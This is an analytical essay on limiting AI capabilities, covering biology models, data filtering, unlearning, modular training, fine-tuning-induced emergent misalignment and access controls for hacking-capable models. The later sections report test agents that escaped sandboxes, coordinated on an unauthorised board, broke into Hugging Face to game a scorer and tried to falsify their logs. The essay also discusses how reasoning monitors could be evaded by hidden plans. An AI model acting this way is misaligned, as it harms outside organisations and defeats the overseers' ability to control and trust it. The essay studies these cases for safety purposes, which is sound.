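In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues showed that people could redirect a drug-discovery model to propose toxic molecules. The model needed no general reasoning to do this. It was useful to chemists because it could predict how molecules affect the body, and those predictions also have harmful uses.

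The later work on viruses used Evo 2 and its predecessor, Evo 1. These models work much like language models but predict genetic sequences instead of text (Ozkan, 2026, *Scientists use AI to design new viruses for the first time*). They are fairly broad within biology. Evo 2, which learned from the genomes of organisms ranging from bacteria to humans, can estimate the effect of a mutation and write new sequences, but it can't hold a conversation or plan a project.

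Researchers at Stanford University and Arc Institute used the two models to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect only bacteria. The work first appeared in 2025, and *Science* published it in August 2026. Of the 285 designs they built, 16 produced viruses that reproduced and killed bacteria, according to Xinhua's *AI used to design novel bacteriophage genomes in the lab* (2026). Some of these viruses beat a natural virus of the same type in direct competition. A mixture of the new viruses also killed bacteria that had become resistant to the natural virus, which is promising for treating infections that antibiotics no longer cure.

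These viruses can't infect people, and the project was legitimate medical research. The work is relevant to misuse because it shows that a model without general reasoning can design an entire working virus. In a commentary on the study, Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University called for a law requiring companies that make DNA to screen orders for dangerous sequences.

### What Evo 2 and ESM3 did not learn

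Developers have tried to limit such models by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. Arc Institute left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including all animals and plants. The developers of ESM3, a protein model, trained its open version, ESM3-open, without sequences found only in viruses or anything on the American government's list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. They also removed the model's ability to follow prompts about viruses and toxins.

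When Evo 2 came out, Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code for all domains of life with Evo 2* claimed that the model would not return productive answers about the excluded pathogens. A year later, the institute reported that the omission had weakened Evo 2's predictions about human viruses. Testers who tried to get harmful viral proteins from it obtained "effectively random" sequences.

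Those tests apply to the model as released. But *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* states that the developers published the model's parameters and training code. Anyone with enough skill and computing power can therefore train it further. Two groups have studied how well the omission still limits the model after further training.

In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) trained Evo 2 further on viruses that infect people. They then tested it on the virus that causes COVID-19, which was not in its training data, to see whether it could identify mutations that help the virus escape antibodies. Vaccine designers also want to identify these mutations. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, the released model did no better than guessing and the retrained one scored 0.59. EVEscape, a narrow program built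 for this task, scored 0.8.

In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) found that after further training on some viruses, Evo 2 soon handled their close relatives as well as it handled harmless DNA. With more distant relatives, it improved only a little in one case and not significantly in another. Further training also raised the average correlation between its predictions of mutations' effects and the measured effects from 0.034 to 0.164, much closer to the result for ESM 2, an older protein model whose developers had not filtered out these viruses. Wei and colleagues conclude that current filtering "may not be particularly effective", although they note that it has sometimes held up better in language models.

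This conclusion seems right for a determined expert, but neither group recovered much ability. A score of 0.59 is closer to guesswork than to EVEscape's score, and a correlation of 0.164 is weak. Both groups measured how well the model predicts, which is easier to study safely than whether it can design a working virus. On this evidence, leaving out data stops casual misuse of Evo 2 and makes expert misuse somewhat harder. But as Black and colleagues point out, a model that knows little about viruses is also less useful for designing vaccines.

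The EVEscape result also shows that limiting the broadest model in a field does little to limit the specialised ones. Even if the omission from Evo 2 had worked perfectly, this ability would still have been available, because EVEscape, a narrower program, was already better at it.

### General assistants that run specialised tools

A chat model that can't predict a protein's structure can still ask AlphaFold to do it. This is called tool use, and it works roughly as follows:

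1. A scientist asks an AI research assistant which of several redesigned enzymes is most likely to keep its shape.
2. The language model writes a request that names a program and supplies the input, such as an amino acid sequence.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and returns the result.
4. The language model reads the result and then answers the question, runs the program again or tries a different one.

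Liu and colleagues note that the language model's reasoning stays outside the predictor. The language model can change the input but not how the predictor turns it into a structure, so the predictor remains as narrow as before. But the combined system is broad, since it can also read the literature, choose which protein to study and write up the findings.

Tool use also lets a company under competitive pressure to offer a general product connect its specialised models to a language model without changing them. Google DeepMind develops Gemini, AlphaFold and GraphCast, and it hasn't needed to merge them to sell a research assistant that uses all three kinds of ability. Narrow models can survive this way, but users lose the safety of dealing only with narrow systems.

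*Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 15 general models could use specialised biology tools in a protein-design project with obvious potential for misuse. The researchers, who work at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, have kept the sensitive details secret. The project involved two specialised models, AlphaFold 3 and ProteinMPNN, which proposes sequences that should fold into a given shape. The researchers divided the project into a planning task and eight practical steps, and each general model attempted each of these ten times.

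Seven of the models, all from OpenAI or Anthropic, refused every task. Among the others, only Google's Gemini 3 Pro got full marks at least once on each of the eight steps. It got full marks every time on four steps, and in 30%, 30%, 50% and 60% of attempts on the other four. If success on each step is independent of the others, it would complete the whole sequence about 2.7% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.027).

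Eleven human specialists did three of the tasks, with time limits and without AI assistance. The table gives average scores out of 1.

| Task | Human specialists | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning the whole project | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Producing new sequences with ProteinMPNN | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Choosing the best designs from AlphaFold 3's results | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

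On the second task, specialists who met the study's preferred qualifications, including experience with such tools, averaged 0.94, and the rest averaged 0.72. Claude Sonnet 4 therefore operated ProteinMPNN better than qualified scientists who were new to this kind of software. But that group had only four people, and their scores varied widely.

The test was easier than a real project in some respects. The researchers had installed the software in advance, and when a step depended on earlier ones, they supplied the correct earlier answers. Nobody made or tested any of the proteins. But the models tested date from 2025, and newer ones are probably better at running tools.

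All the refusals came from general models. ProteinMPNN processes any structure it receives because it handles only protein shapes and can't assess what a design is for. A general model can recognise a suspicious request and refuse it, although Claude Sonnet 4 took part in this project while four other Claude models refused. This safeguard depends on breadth, so a narrow tool can't have it by itself.

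### Skill and intention

Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* argues that the debate over artificial general intelligence distracts from more immediate threats. It accepts that loss of control depends on general AI, but points out that an expert who wanted to create a new biological weapon would need only a model with powerful biological abilities, and many organisations are building such models.

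The person in that example is already an expert and already intends to do harm, and the usual reply is that very few people are both. The bacteriophage study supports this reply to some extent, because the researchers were specialists with a well-equipped laboratory and were designing something with only 11 genes. Evo 2's developers say that making large pieces of DNA and putting them into living cells is slow and expensive, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Evo 2 marks first year as the largest fully open biological AI model*. Turning a computer design into a working organism therefore still takes considerable work.

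Black and colleagues give a reason to be less reassured, which is that a treatment has to work reliably, while someone trying to cause harm can tolerate many failures. A success rate of 16 in 285 would be far too low for a finished medicine but might not deter an attacker. Still, finding the 16 required building and testing all 285, which takes laboratory skill that most would-be attackers lack.

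The stronger objection is that a general model can now supply some of the missing expertise, whereas the reply assumes a person working alone with a difficult tool. In Cai and colleagues' study, general models were better than the specialists at planning the project and interpreting the results. The researchers conclude that such models can substantially lower the barriers to protein design. The size of this effect is unknown, because they didn't compare what beginners achieve with and without the models' help, and their test stopped before any laboratory work.

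The need for skill therefore still offers protection, but less than it did when people had to operate these tools by themselves. Narrow biology models are more dangerous when capable general assistants are also available, which is a reason to limit generality. Yet limiting generality would do nothing about experts, who can use the tools without an assistant. The screening that Inglesby and Hanke want would apply to experts and non-experts alike, because it checks DNA orders at the supplier, whatever kind of AI helped to design the DNA.

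## Removing abilities from general models: data filtering, unlearning and smaller networks

If general assistants can supply some of the biological expertise that an attacker lacks, an obvious precaution is to build assistants without that expertise. Developers can filter the training data so that a model never learns the subject, train a finished model to unlearn it, or make a much smaller model from a large one, keeping only what a single job requires.

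Data filtering, unlearning and smaller networks are all meant to limit a model's capabilities, but they have different aims. Filtering and unlearning usually reduce a model's knowledge of one subject but leave it general, so they mainly help against misuse. Of the three, only a small single-purpose model could be a narrow system.

### Filtering the training data

O'Brien and Casper led a test of filtering by EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the UK AI Security Institute. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary web text and some on filtered text. Their full filter works like this:

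1. A language model goes through 24,453 documents on potentially hazardous biology and lists their key terms.
2. Software searches every training document for those terms and keeps any document with fewer than two of them, which is about 92% of the total.
3. A small classifier, which has learned from nearly 200,000 labelled examples, checks the remaining documents and discards those it rates as hazardous.
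4. The developer trains a new model on whatever is left.

The strictest version skips the classifier and discards every document that contains two or more of the terms, about 8% of the main training data. The classifier used only 0.83% as much computation as training the model did.

To measure the effect, the researchers used a public set of multiple-choice questions that are harmless in themselves but cover biology related to bioweapons. The test is easy to game, since always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could guess from the options alone. The filtered models did no better than chance on a harder version, where they couldn't compare the options. Filtering caused no apparent loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension.

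The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text on hazardous biology. The filtered models resisted this far better than models with safeguards added after training. Those safeguards typically fail within a few hundred steps. The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, so computing power would not be much of an obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues think finding good data might be, because the documents and questions they used had cost their makers over $200,000.

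A filtered model can still use information in its prompt. The researchers tested this with 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant summary. A chatbot with web search could therefore look up much of what filtering had removed. The researchers point out that a person could do the same search without a chatbot. That point is strong for a single fact but weaker for a project, where the model can also decide what to look up and how to use it. Adding an unlearning method called circuit breaking made the models worse at using information in the prompt, but none of the defences withstood fine-tuning combined with a prompt that contained the answer.

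These models were also fairly weak. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the models answered half of the original hazard questions correctly, and never turned the models into chatbots. The results show that filtering can keep facts out of a model of this size, but not how well a much stronger model would work out the missing facts for itself.

Filtering seems to work better for knowledge than for behaviour. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, while a tendency such as rudeness can develop without any precise knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also finds that filtering is more effective for broad fields of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. Filtering may therefore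 work poorly against deception and persuasion, two of the skills that a system would need to escape human control.

### Hiding words instead of documents

A filter that discards whole documents loses a lot of harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) notes that O'Brien's classifier caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but that only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous.

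*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tests removing individual tokens from training data. If a history article has one paragraph about a drug's dosage, the method hides that paragraph and trains on the rest. Rathi and Radford's models were too small to have dangerous abilities, so they removed medicine as a stand-in and tried to preserve the closely related field of biology.

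The study's largest model had 1.8 billion parameters. After token filtering, it predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Filtering whole documents had a much smaller effect, equivalent to training with about a thirtieth of the computation. The token-filtered model scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions and showed no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects. The effect also grew with model size, which is encouraging, although the leading commercial models are far larger than any in the study.

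Rathi and Radford also found that their filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered one did. They were testing a common worry about filtering, that a model may need to know about a dangerous subject to recognise and refuse questions about it.

### Why unlearning wears off

Unlearning starts from a finished model, so it is much cheaper than training a new one. In a typical method, the developer collects some text containing the unwanted knowledge and some containing knowledge worth keeping. Further training then scrambles the model's internal activity on the unwanted text while leaving its activity on the other text roughly unchanged.

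When other researchers have tested unlearned models, they have usually recovered the removed knowledge. Shilov and colleagues list studies that did so by fine-tuning on the removed subject or on something unrelated, by using prompts designed to get around restrictions, or by rephrasing the question. O'Brien and colleagues found that training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, while their filtered models still lacked the knowledge. A company could therefore accidentally restore a dangerous ability while adapting an unlearned model to its own documents.

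Shilov and colleagues compared methods directly, using small models trained on Wikipedia. They measured how much biology text each model needed before it predicted biology text as well as a model trained on all of Wikipedia.

| Method | Biology text needed to restore the knowledge |
|---|---|
| Unlearning (a leading method called RMU) | 13 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million tokens |
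| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment articles | 92 million tokens |
| Confining biology to a removable part of the network | 92 million tokens |

Filtering therefore lasted about seven times as long as unlearning, but it only delayed relearning.

Unlearning seems to be weak even in an idealised form. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a model that had unwanted knowledge to imitate one that had never seen that information. A few steps of fine-tuning still brought the knowledge back. This suggests that a model can learn to answer as if it lacked the knowledge while still retaining it.

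The researchers had more success when they trained a new network, starting from random numbers, to imitate the unlearned model. The new network learned the wanted abilities but not the unwanted ones. Companies already distil large models into smaller ones to save money, so they could add an unlearning step first. The finding is also mildly reassuring about Waymo's taxis, if the small models in the cars also start from random numbers.

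### Putting an ability where developers can delete it

The last row of the table refers to a method that plans for the removal before training starts. Shilov and colleagues call it Selective Gradient Masking, and it has four steps:

1. The developer reserves a small part of the network for the unwanted subject, in this case biology.
2. When the training text is about biology, only the reserved part changes.
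3. When the text is clearly about something else, the reserved part is switched off, so that the rest of the network learns to work without it.
4. After training, the developer sets the reserved part to zero.

Labelling mistakes do less harm with this method than with filtering. If a filter misses a biology article, the whole model learns from it, but with this method a mislabelled article tends to change mostly the reserved part, which already handles similar text. However, the model learned everything else about 6% more slowly, and the main test used a model with only 254 million parameters.

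Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects at once. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module to the network for each sensitive subject. One of their models had 800 million parameters and separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for a company's private code. After a single training run, the developer can switch on any combination of modules. With data filtering, a developer who wanted five versions would have to train five models.

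In tests on models of up to 5 billion parameters, switching off a module had nearly the same effect as filtering out its subject. The gap between ordinary models and models without the subject widened as the models grew. But the researchers tried to restore the removed abilities with only about half a million tokens per subject, compared with 300 million in O'Brien's test, and they expect a better-equipped attacker to recover some of the ability.

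The protection GRAM gives depends on who has the complete model. Someone who downloads a copy without the virology module has a model with a real capability limit. A company that keeps the complete model on its own servers can switch the module on for a vaccine laboratory and off for everyone else. Members of the public then can't use a clever prompt to bring out the ability, but the company still has to decide whom to trust with the module and protect it from theft.

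Developers probably can't get the same result by removing parts of an ordinary model. Many large models use a design called mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many small sub-networks, or "experts". *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026) removed groups of experts that appeared to specialise in the same subject, such as mathematics or programming, and compared the damage with the effect of removing the same number at random. Most of the apparent specialisation disappeared in this comparison. *EMO* (2026) instead encouraged specialisation during training by making all the tokens in a document use a shared pool of experts. Small groups of experts then worked well on their own, and the full model performed as well as an ordinary one. This helps developers who want a smaller model, but it doesn't show that removing a group would reliably remove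 an ability.

### Making a small model for one job

Developers who want a narrow language model could train it only on text about its job. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, studied why this sometimes fails. They trained small networks to tell whether certain positions in a string of ones and zeros held an odd or an even number of ones. Four easy tasks each involved four positions, and one hard task involved all sixteen.

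None of the 40 networks trained only on the hard task learned it within 2 billion examples. When the training also included the four easy tasks, 27 out of 40 networks learned the hard one, most within about 200 million examples. This is probably because the networks first learned the easy tasks and then combined the four answers, which is much simpler than working with sixteen positions at once.

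Something similar may help explain why general models are so good at specialised work. A model may learn to debug programs more easily if it already knows arithmetic, logic and what the comments mean. But the researchers call their task "fairly contrived" and point out that self-driving cars don't need to learn from a broad collection of text. The extra tasks in the experiment were also the components of the hard one, so the result supports teaching a narrow model the skills its job builds on, which may be far fewer than the skills a general model learns from the web.

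When broad training is necessary, a developer can start with a general model and shrink it. Michaud and colleagues compared two methods. In pruning, the developer estimates how much each part of the network contributes to the chosen task, deletes the parts that contribute least and trains the remainder on the task to recover lost performance. In distillation, the developer trains a small new network to reproduce the large network's outputs on that task.

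Pruning did better in both of their practical tests. In the first, recognising handwritten even digits, pruning reached 97% accuracy with fewer examples and smaller networks. The second was to predict text in Python programs. A pruned version of Llama-3.2-1B, a general model with about a billion parameters, needed less data to reach a given accuracy than a new network of the same size, whether or not the new network was distilled from a larger Llama model. This comparison leaves out the cost of training the general model, which is fair if somebody else has already trained it.

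However, a smaller model isn't necessarily a narrower one. In the Python test, deleting parts at random worked about as well as deleting the least useful ones, after some further training. This suggests that the network has no separate set of Python parts to keep. The researchers didn't test what else their pruned language models could do. In the networks trained on ones and zeros, they could often recover some of an unrelated skill after pruning. They could remove it properly by first training the network with a penalty that pushed unneeded connections towards zero, but they showed this only on the toy task.

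For safety, distillation may be the better choice even though pruning is more efficient, since Lee and colleagues found that a new network did not acquire the unwanted abilities. None of these studies compared how well the two methods remove such abilities. Michaud and colleagues also raise the possibility that strong narrow copies of general models can't exist. A developer could in principle extract the useful skills if a model's breadth comes from many separate ones, but if it comes from a single general way of reasoning, a narrow copy might have to keep most of that reasoning to perform well.

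### Narrow training can change behaviour everywhere

Ordinary fine-tuning is the most common way to make a specialised language model, and it can have effects far outside the chosen speciality. Jan Betley and colleagues reported such effects in 2025 after training GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. They used 6,000 examples, according to Nature Asia, in which nobody had asked for the flaws and the assistant didn't mention them.

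In conversations unrelated to code, the trained model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. When a user complained about her husband, it suggested having him killed. Science Media Centre Spain's *Study warns that misaligned AI models can spread harmful behaviours* (2026) gives the rate of such answers as 20%, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. The researchers called this pattern emergent misalignment. Misalignment is behaviour that conflicts with what a system's developers intended.

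Others have reproduced the effect, but its size varies a lot between models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that GPT-4o became 23 percentage points more deceptive on one test after training on the same kind of code. It also cites earlier work that found no effect in Qwen3-32B, an open model. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports worse behaviour in all four of the larger models it tested, two from OpenAI and two from the Qwen family.

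The leading explanation is that these models learned about malicious characters from their original training text, and fine-tuning on bad examples makes them act like one. Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for patterns of activity inside GPT-4o that could produce the effect. The pattern with the largest effect responded strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters, and strengthening it made the original model misbehave. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, ran similar experiments on four open models and got misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They traced the patterns to web pages about villains and domination. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* adds that patterns associated with a helpful assistant also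 weaken.

This explanation is still in some doubt. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that small details of the training data had a large influence. In its first tests, a few good examples seemed to fix a misaligned model almost immediately, largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. It also found little evidence of a stable internal sign of misalignment.

Wang and colleagues report that a few hundred harmless examples restore good behaviour. But some of the researchers who discovered the problem have since shown that such cures can hide it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. When the researchers asked for the answers in a format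 that resembled code, the rate was 25%. In another experiment, they trained the model on recipes in which only the fish dishes were poisonous. It generally behaved well, but misbehaved when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip.

So a customer who fine-tunes a general model on one task can't assume that its behavior will change only on that task, or that a standard safety test will reveal any other changes. The experiments used deliberately harmful examples, so they don't show that training on ordinary contracts or medical notes has the same effect. But a large collection of real examples may contain some bad ones, and Dubiński and colleagues found hidden misalignment when only 5% of the training data was insecure code.

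The results are evidence against fine-tuning as a way to make a general model narrow, but not against narrow systems themselves, because the misbehaviour depended on what the model had already learned from broad training. If someone trained AlphaFold on false structures, it would predict proteins badly, but it wouldn't imitate malicious characters because it hasn't learned about any.

### What customers would miss

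Developers can remove some abilities from a model with very little effect on their business. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a new language model, reports filtering out sexual material and unnecessary personal data but leaves filters for individual harms to future work. Few business customers would notice either omission. The same is probably true of detailed knowledge of how to make a virus more dangerous. Vaccine researchers would miss it, as they do with Evo 2, but most people who use a chatbot to write emails or programs would not.

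The technical costs also look affordable, although the figures come from small models. If training a model costs $100 million, a classifier like O'Brien's would add $830,000, and a 6% slowdown would add about $6 million. Five separately filtered models would cost $500 million, compared with roughly $100 million for one GRAM model. By 2025, several leading developers said they filtered their training data for harmful content, which suggests that competition does not prevent filtering. But O'Brien and colleagues point out that none of them gave precise details of what they removed or how they checked that the filtering worked.

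Medicine, which Rathi and Radford chose as a convenient test, would be harder to remove. Many physicians use AI tools, and they would leave a general assistant that knew no medicine for one that did. Cybersecurity is harder still, because the knowledge that helps an attacker break into a program also helps its owner find and fix the weakness. A developer who removed it would have a worse programming assistant, and programmers could easily switch to a rival's. As in the two-firm game, a company that holds back alone loses customers. GRAM could reduce the loss by letting the developer sell the full version to security firms, if the developer can tell which firms are genuine.

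A pruned or distilled model handles a narrower range of tasks than the original but costs less to run. That may suit customers with one large, stable task, such as the online hospital that sorts patients' messages. But the developer can sell the smaller model alongside its general one, so the general model's risks can remain.

The abilities that matter most for loss of control are the hardest to remove without making the product much less useful. Long-term planning is one of them. Developers can't filter it out by removing a small set of documents, because people describe plans in novels, business reports and recipes. It also allows an agent to work for hours without help, which is a large part of what customers pay for.

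## Access rules and permissions: limiting what a general model may do

Developers who can't remove an ability without spoiling the product can leave it in and restrict its use. In 2026 the hardest test of this approach was computer hacking. Anthropic and OpenAI both built general models that they considered too good at breaking into software to sell without restrictions, and released them with different permissions for different customers. In the same year, agents running on both companies' models went beyond their assigned tests and broke into other organisations' systems.

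### Five kinds of limit

Companies usually combine several scope limits, some of which rely on the model itself to behave well.

| Limit | How it works | Does it need the model's cooperation? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The developer trains the model to decline certain requests | Yes |
| Standing instructions, or system prompt | A text that comes before every conversation tells the model what it may do | Yes |
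| Filters | Separate classifiers read requests, answers or planned actions and block some of them | Mostly not, but a filter that reads the model's reasoning needs that reasoning to be candid |
| Restricted tools | Software denies the model internet access, passwords or certain programs | Not unless the model can find a way round |
| Vetted access | The company checks its customers and gives only some of them the full set of functions | No, but it does nothing to restrain the model |

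Companies combine these limits because each one fails fairly often. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests when the company tested it with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's restrictions. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If each attempt against Astra had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would get past the refusals at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.915^10, or 59%, so filters have to catch the requests that the model fails to refuse.

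A second safeguard helps most if it fails for different reasons from the first. If a filter and the model's refusals each miss 10% of harmful requests independently, 1% get past both, but if they miss the same requests, 10% do. In its technical report on the July break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI recommends overlapping controls that work independently and warns companies never to assume that any single one is fully robust.

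Filters also block harmless work. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to disrupt users more at launch than it ultimately wanted, and warned that they might interrupt tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. Security work is affected most, because a defender checking a company's network may send the same request as an attacker. A filter based only on the request can't distinguish the two, so companies have started to check who is sending it.

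### One model under two names

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. Anthropic (2026) described it as a general-purpose model that could code well enough to surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company said it had not trained the model specifically to hack, and that the ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at repairing flaws. This origin makes the ability very hard to remove, because a developer could leave every text about hacking out of the training data and might still get a model that understands programs well enough to hack them.

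Only selected technology and security companies got access to Anthropic's Mythos model, so that they could start repairing important software first. Anthropic used classifiers to monitor their use but not to block it, according to *Section 3*, a summary of the cybersecurity part of the model's safety documentation. For later models on general release, Anthropic planned to block most requests to develop exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw. It put looking for flaws in a milder category. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing a similar release to a small set of companies.

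By November, Anthropic was selling one underlying model under two names, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Fable is widely available and has filters that block exploit writing, practice break-ins and most biology research. When a filter blocks a request, an older and weaker Claude model answers instead. Mythos has looser safeguards, and organisations can apply for it through verification programmes for security and the life sciences.

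Handing blocked requests to a weaker model is a sensible compromise. A customer with an innocent question still gets some help, and an attacker gets no more than the weaker model can provide. Anthropic also reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests in early testing than Fable 5.1, and that its safeguards are just as robust. The filters may have become better at recognising harmless requests, which would be real progress, or they may just be looser. Outsiders can't tell which from the published figures.

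Business customers outside the verification programme can also use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws and tracks their repair. The product has a narrow purpose but runs on the same general model. Drexler's revised forecast describes this kind of arrangement.

### Astra's restricted functions

OpenAI made similar choices a few months later. On 7 August, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, and on 1 September it confirmed that rating. OpenAI gives a model this rating if it meets either of two conditions:

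- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits for them, without human help.
- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when someone gives it only a general goal.

In tests led by experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

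OpenAI planned to make Astra widely available but limit its most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. A programme called Daybreak Blue would then give more defenders access to those functions. OpenAI refuses a wider range of requests from accounts it considers risky.

OpenAI distinguishes the danger of a malicious user from that of a model that takes harmful actions nobody authorised. Vetting customers helps only with the first. For the second, classifiers monitor Astra's reasoning and actions while it works and stop anything that looks unauthorised. The user may then have to review the action before the task continues. OpenAI acknowledges that these monitors can't replace a well-behaved model as models become more capable.

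### What removal cannot offer

Scope limits let a company keep an ability available to the people who need it. Anthropic's *Defense at the pace threats now demand* reports that Mozilla used Mythos Preview to ship 271 extra fixes in its April release of Firefox, more than twenty times its monthly average. If Anthropic had managed to remove the model's hacking ability, Mozilla would probably have lost much of that help. Modular training such as GRAM could also give different customers access to different abilities, but researchers have tried it only on small models and on subjects that are easier to separate from the rest of what a model learns.

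Permissions are also quick to change. When testers find a new jailbreak, a company can update its filters without training another model, and it can tighten the rules for only one suspicious account. Filters can also restrict the use of abilities that developers can't realistically remove, such as long-term planning. For example, a monitor can stop an agent from opening a forbidden file, regardless of how the agent planned to reach it.

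These restrictions work only while the company runs the model on its own computers. Someone who steals the parameters, or downloads them from a developer that gives them away, can run the model without the filters and train away its refusals. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) predicts that many other companies' models, including openly available ones, will soon have comparable hacking abilities. If so, restrictions on Mythos and Astra mainly give defenders a head start.

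### Agents that went beyond their task

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can write working exploits. To measure the models' full ability, it had switched off the filters in the versions customers use. It ran the models as agents in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) and intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by an OpenAI model, and some of those were probably impossible.

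Agents that were stuck on such tasks began looking for ways to cheat. They found a way to leave messages for each other, and then a way onto the internet. Two staff members of METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, both independent AI safety organisations, investigated the agents' behaviour. They counted roughly 1,200 agents on the unauthorised message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 700 of the agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. They gained control of some of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

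The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. They expected it to check whether they had reached each answer in the intended way. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was unethical or outside their task. A few refused, but over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack grew soon joined in. OpenAI also describes an agent that stopped because it judged the next step unauthorised, then carried on after another agent posted an approval it had no right to give.

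The break-in is unusually good evidence that loss of control takes several skills at once. Besides hacking, the agents planned over several days, divided up the work, persuaded each other to risk failing their own tasks and tried to falsify their records. A program that could only find software flaws could not have organised this. But the agents were trying to get a passing score, so the incident doesn't show how well they could have stayed out of their operators' control if that had been their goal.

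There were other cases. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its own hacking tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that Claude models had reached the internet during tests and gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic then raised its rating for one category of risk, which includes models tampering with an organisation's systems, from "very low" to "low", according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). In September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

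### What the investigators concluded

OpenAI thinks the safeguards on its customer products, which it had not applied to the test, would have prevented the break-in. In later experiments, using the instructions and surrounding software from those products made a model more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside its task. OpenAI also found that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

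The company ran these tests itself and had improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident, so the monitors may do less well against something new. A hundredfold reduction is less reassuring when a company runs tens of thousands of agents. If the reduction applied evenly, 700 attackers would become about seven, and agents that share their discoveries may need only one to find the way out, though seven agents would have had far fewer discoveries to share.

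People were also slow to act on what they saw. An internal team noticed the agents' messages and forbade internet access in late May. OpenAI reports that a security alert on 27 June led staff to a test using the shared system in the same way, and that they saw no need to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focused more on these missed warnings than on the technical flaws. Monitoring limits a model only if someone has the authority to stop a run and uses it.

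Many agents looked for ways to falsify the record of their actions, and Wijk and colleagues found small-scale falsification in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI maintains that the attempts it observed did not affect the logs that its graders and monitors see. But the agents seemed to make no effort to disguise their reasoning, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read it. This openness made the later investigation, and the case for monitoring, much stronger. A monitor that reads reasoning depends on models continuing to write it openly. If a future model learned to plan without writing the plan down, or wrote a false one, the monitor could check only the model's actions.

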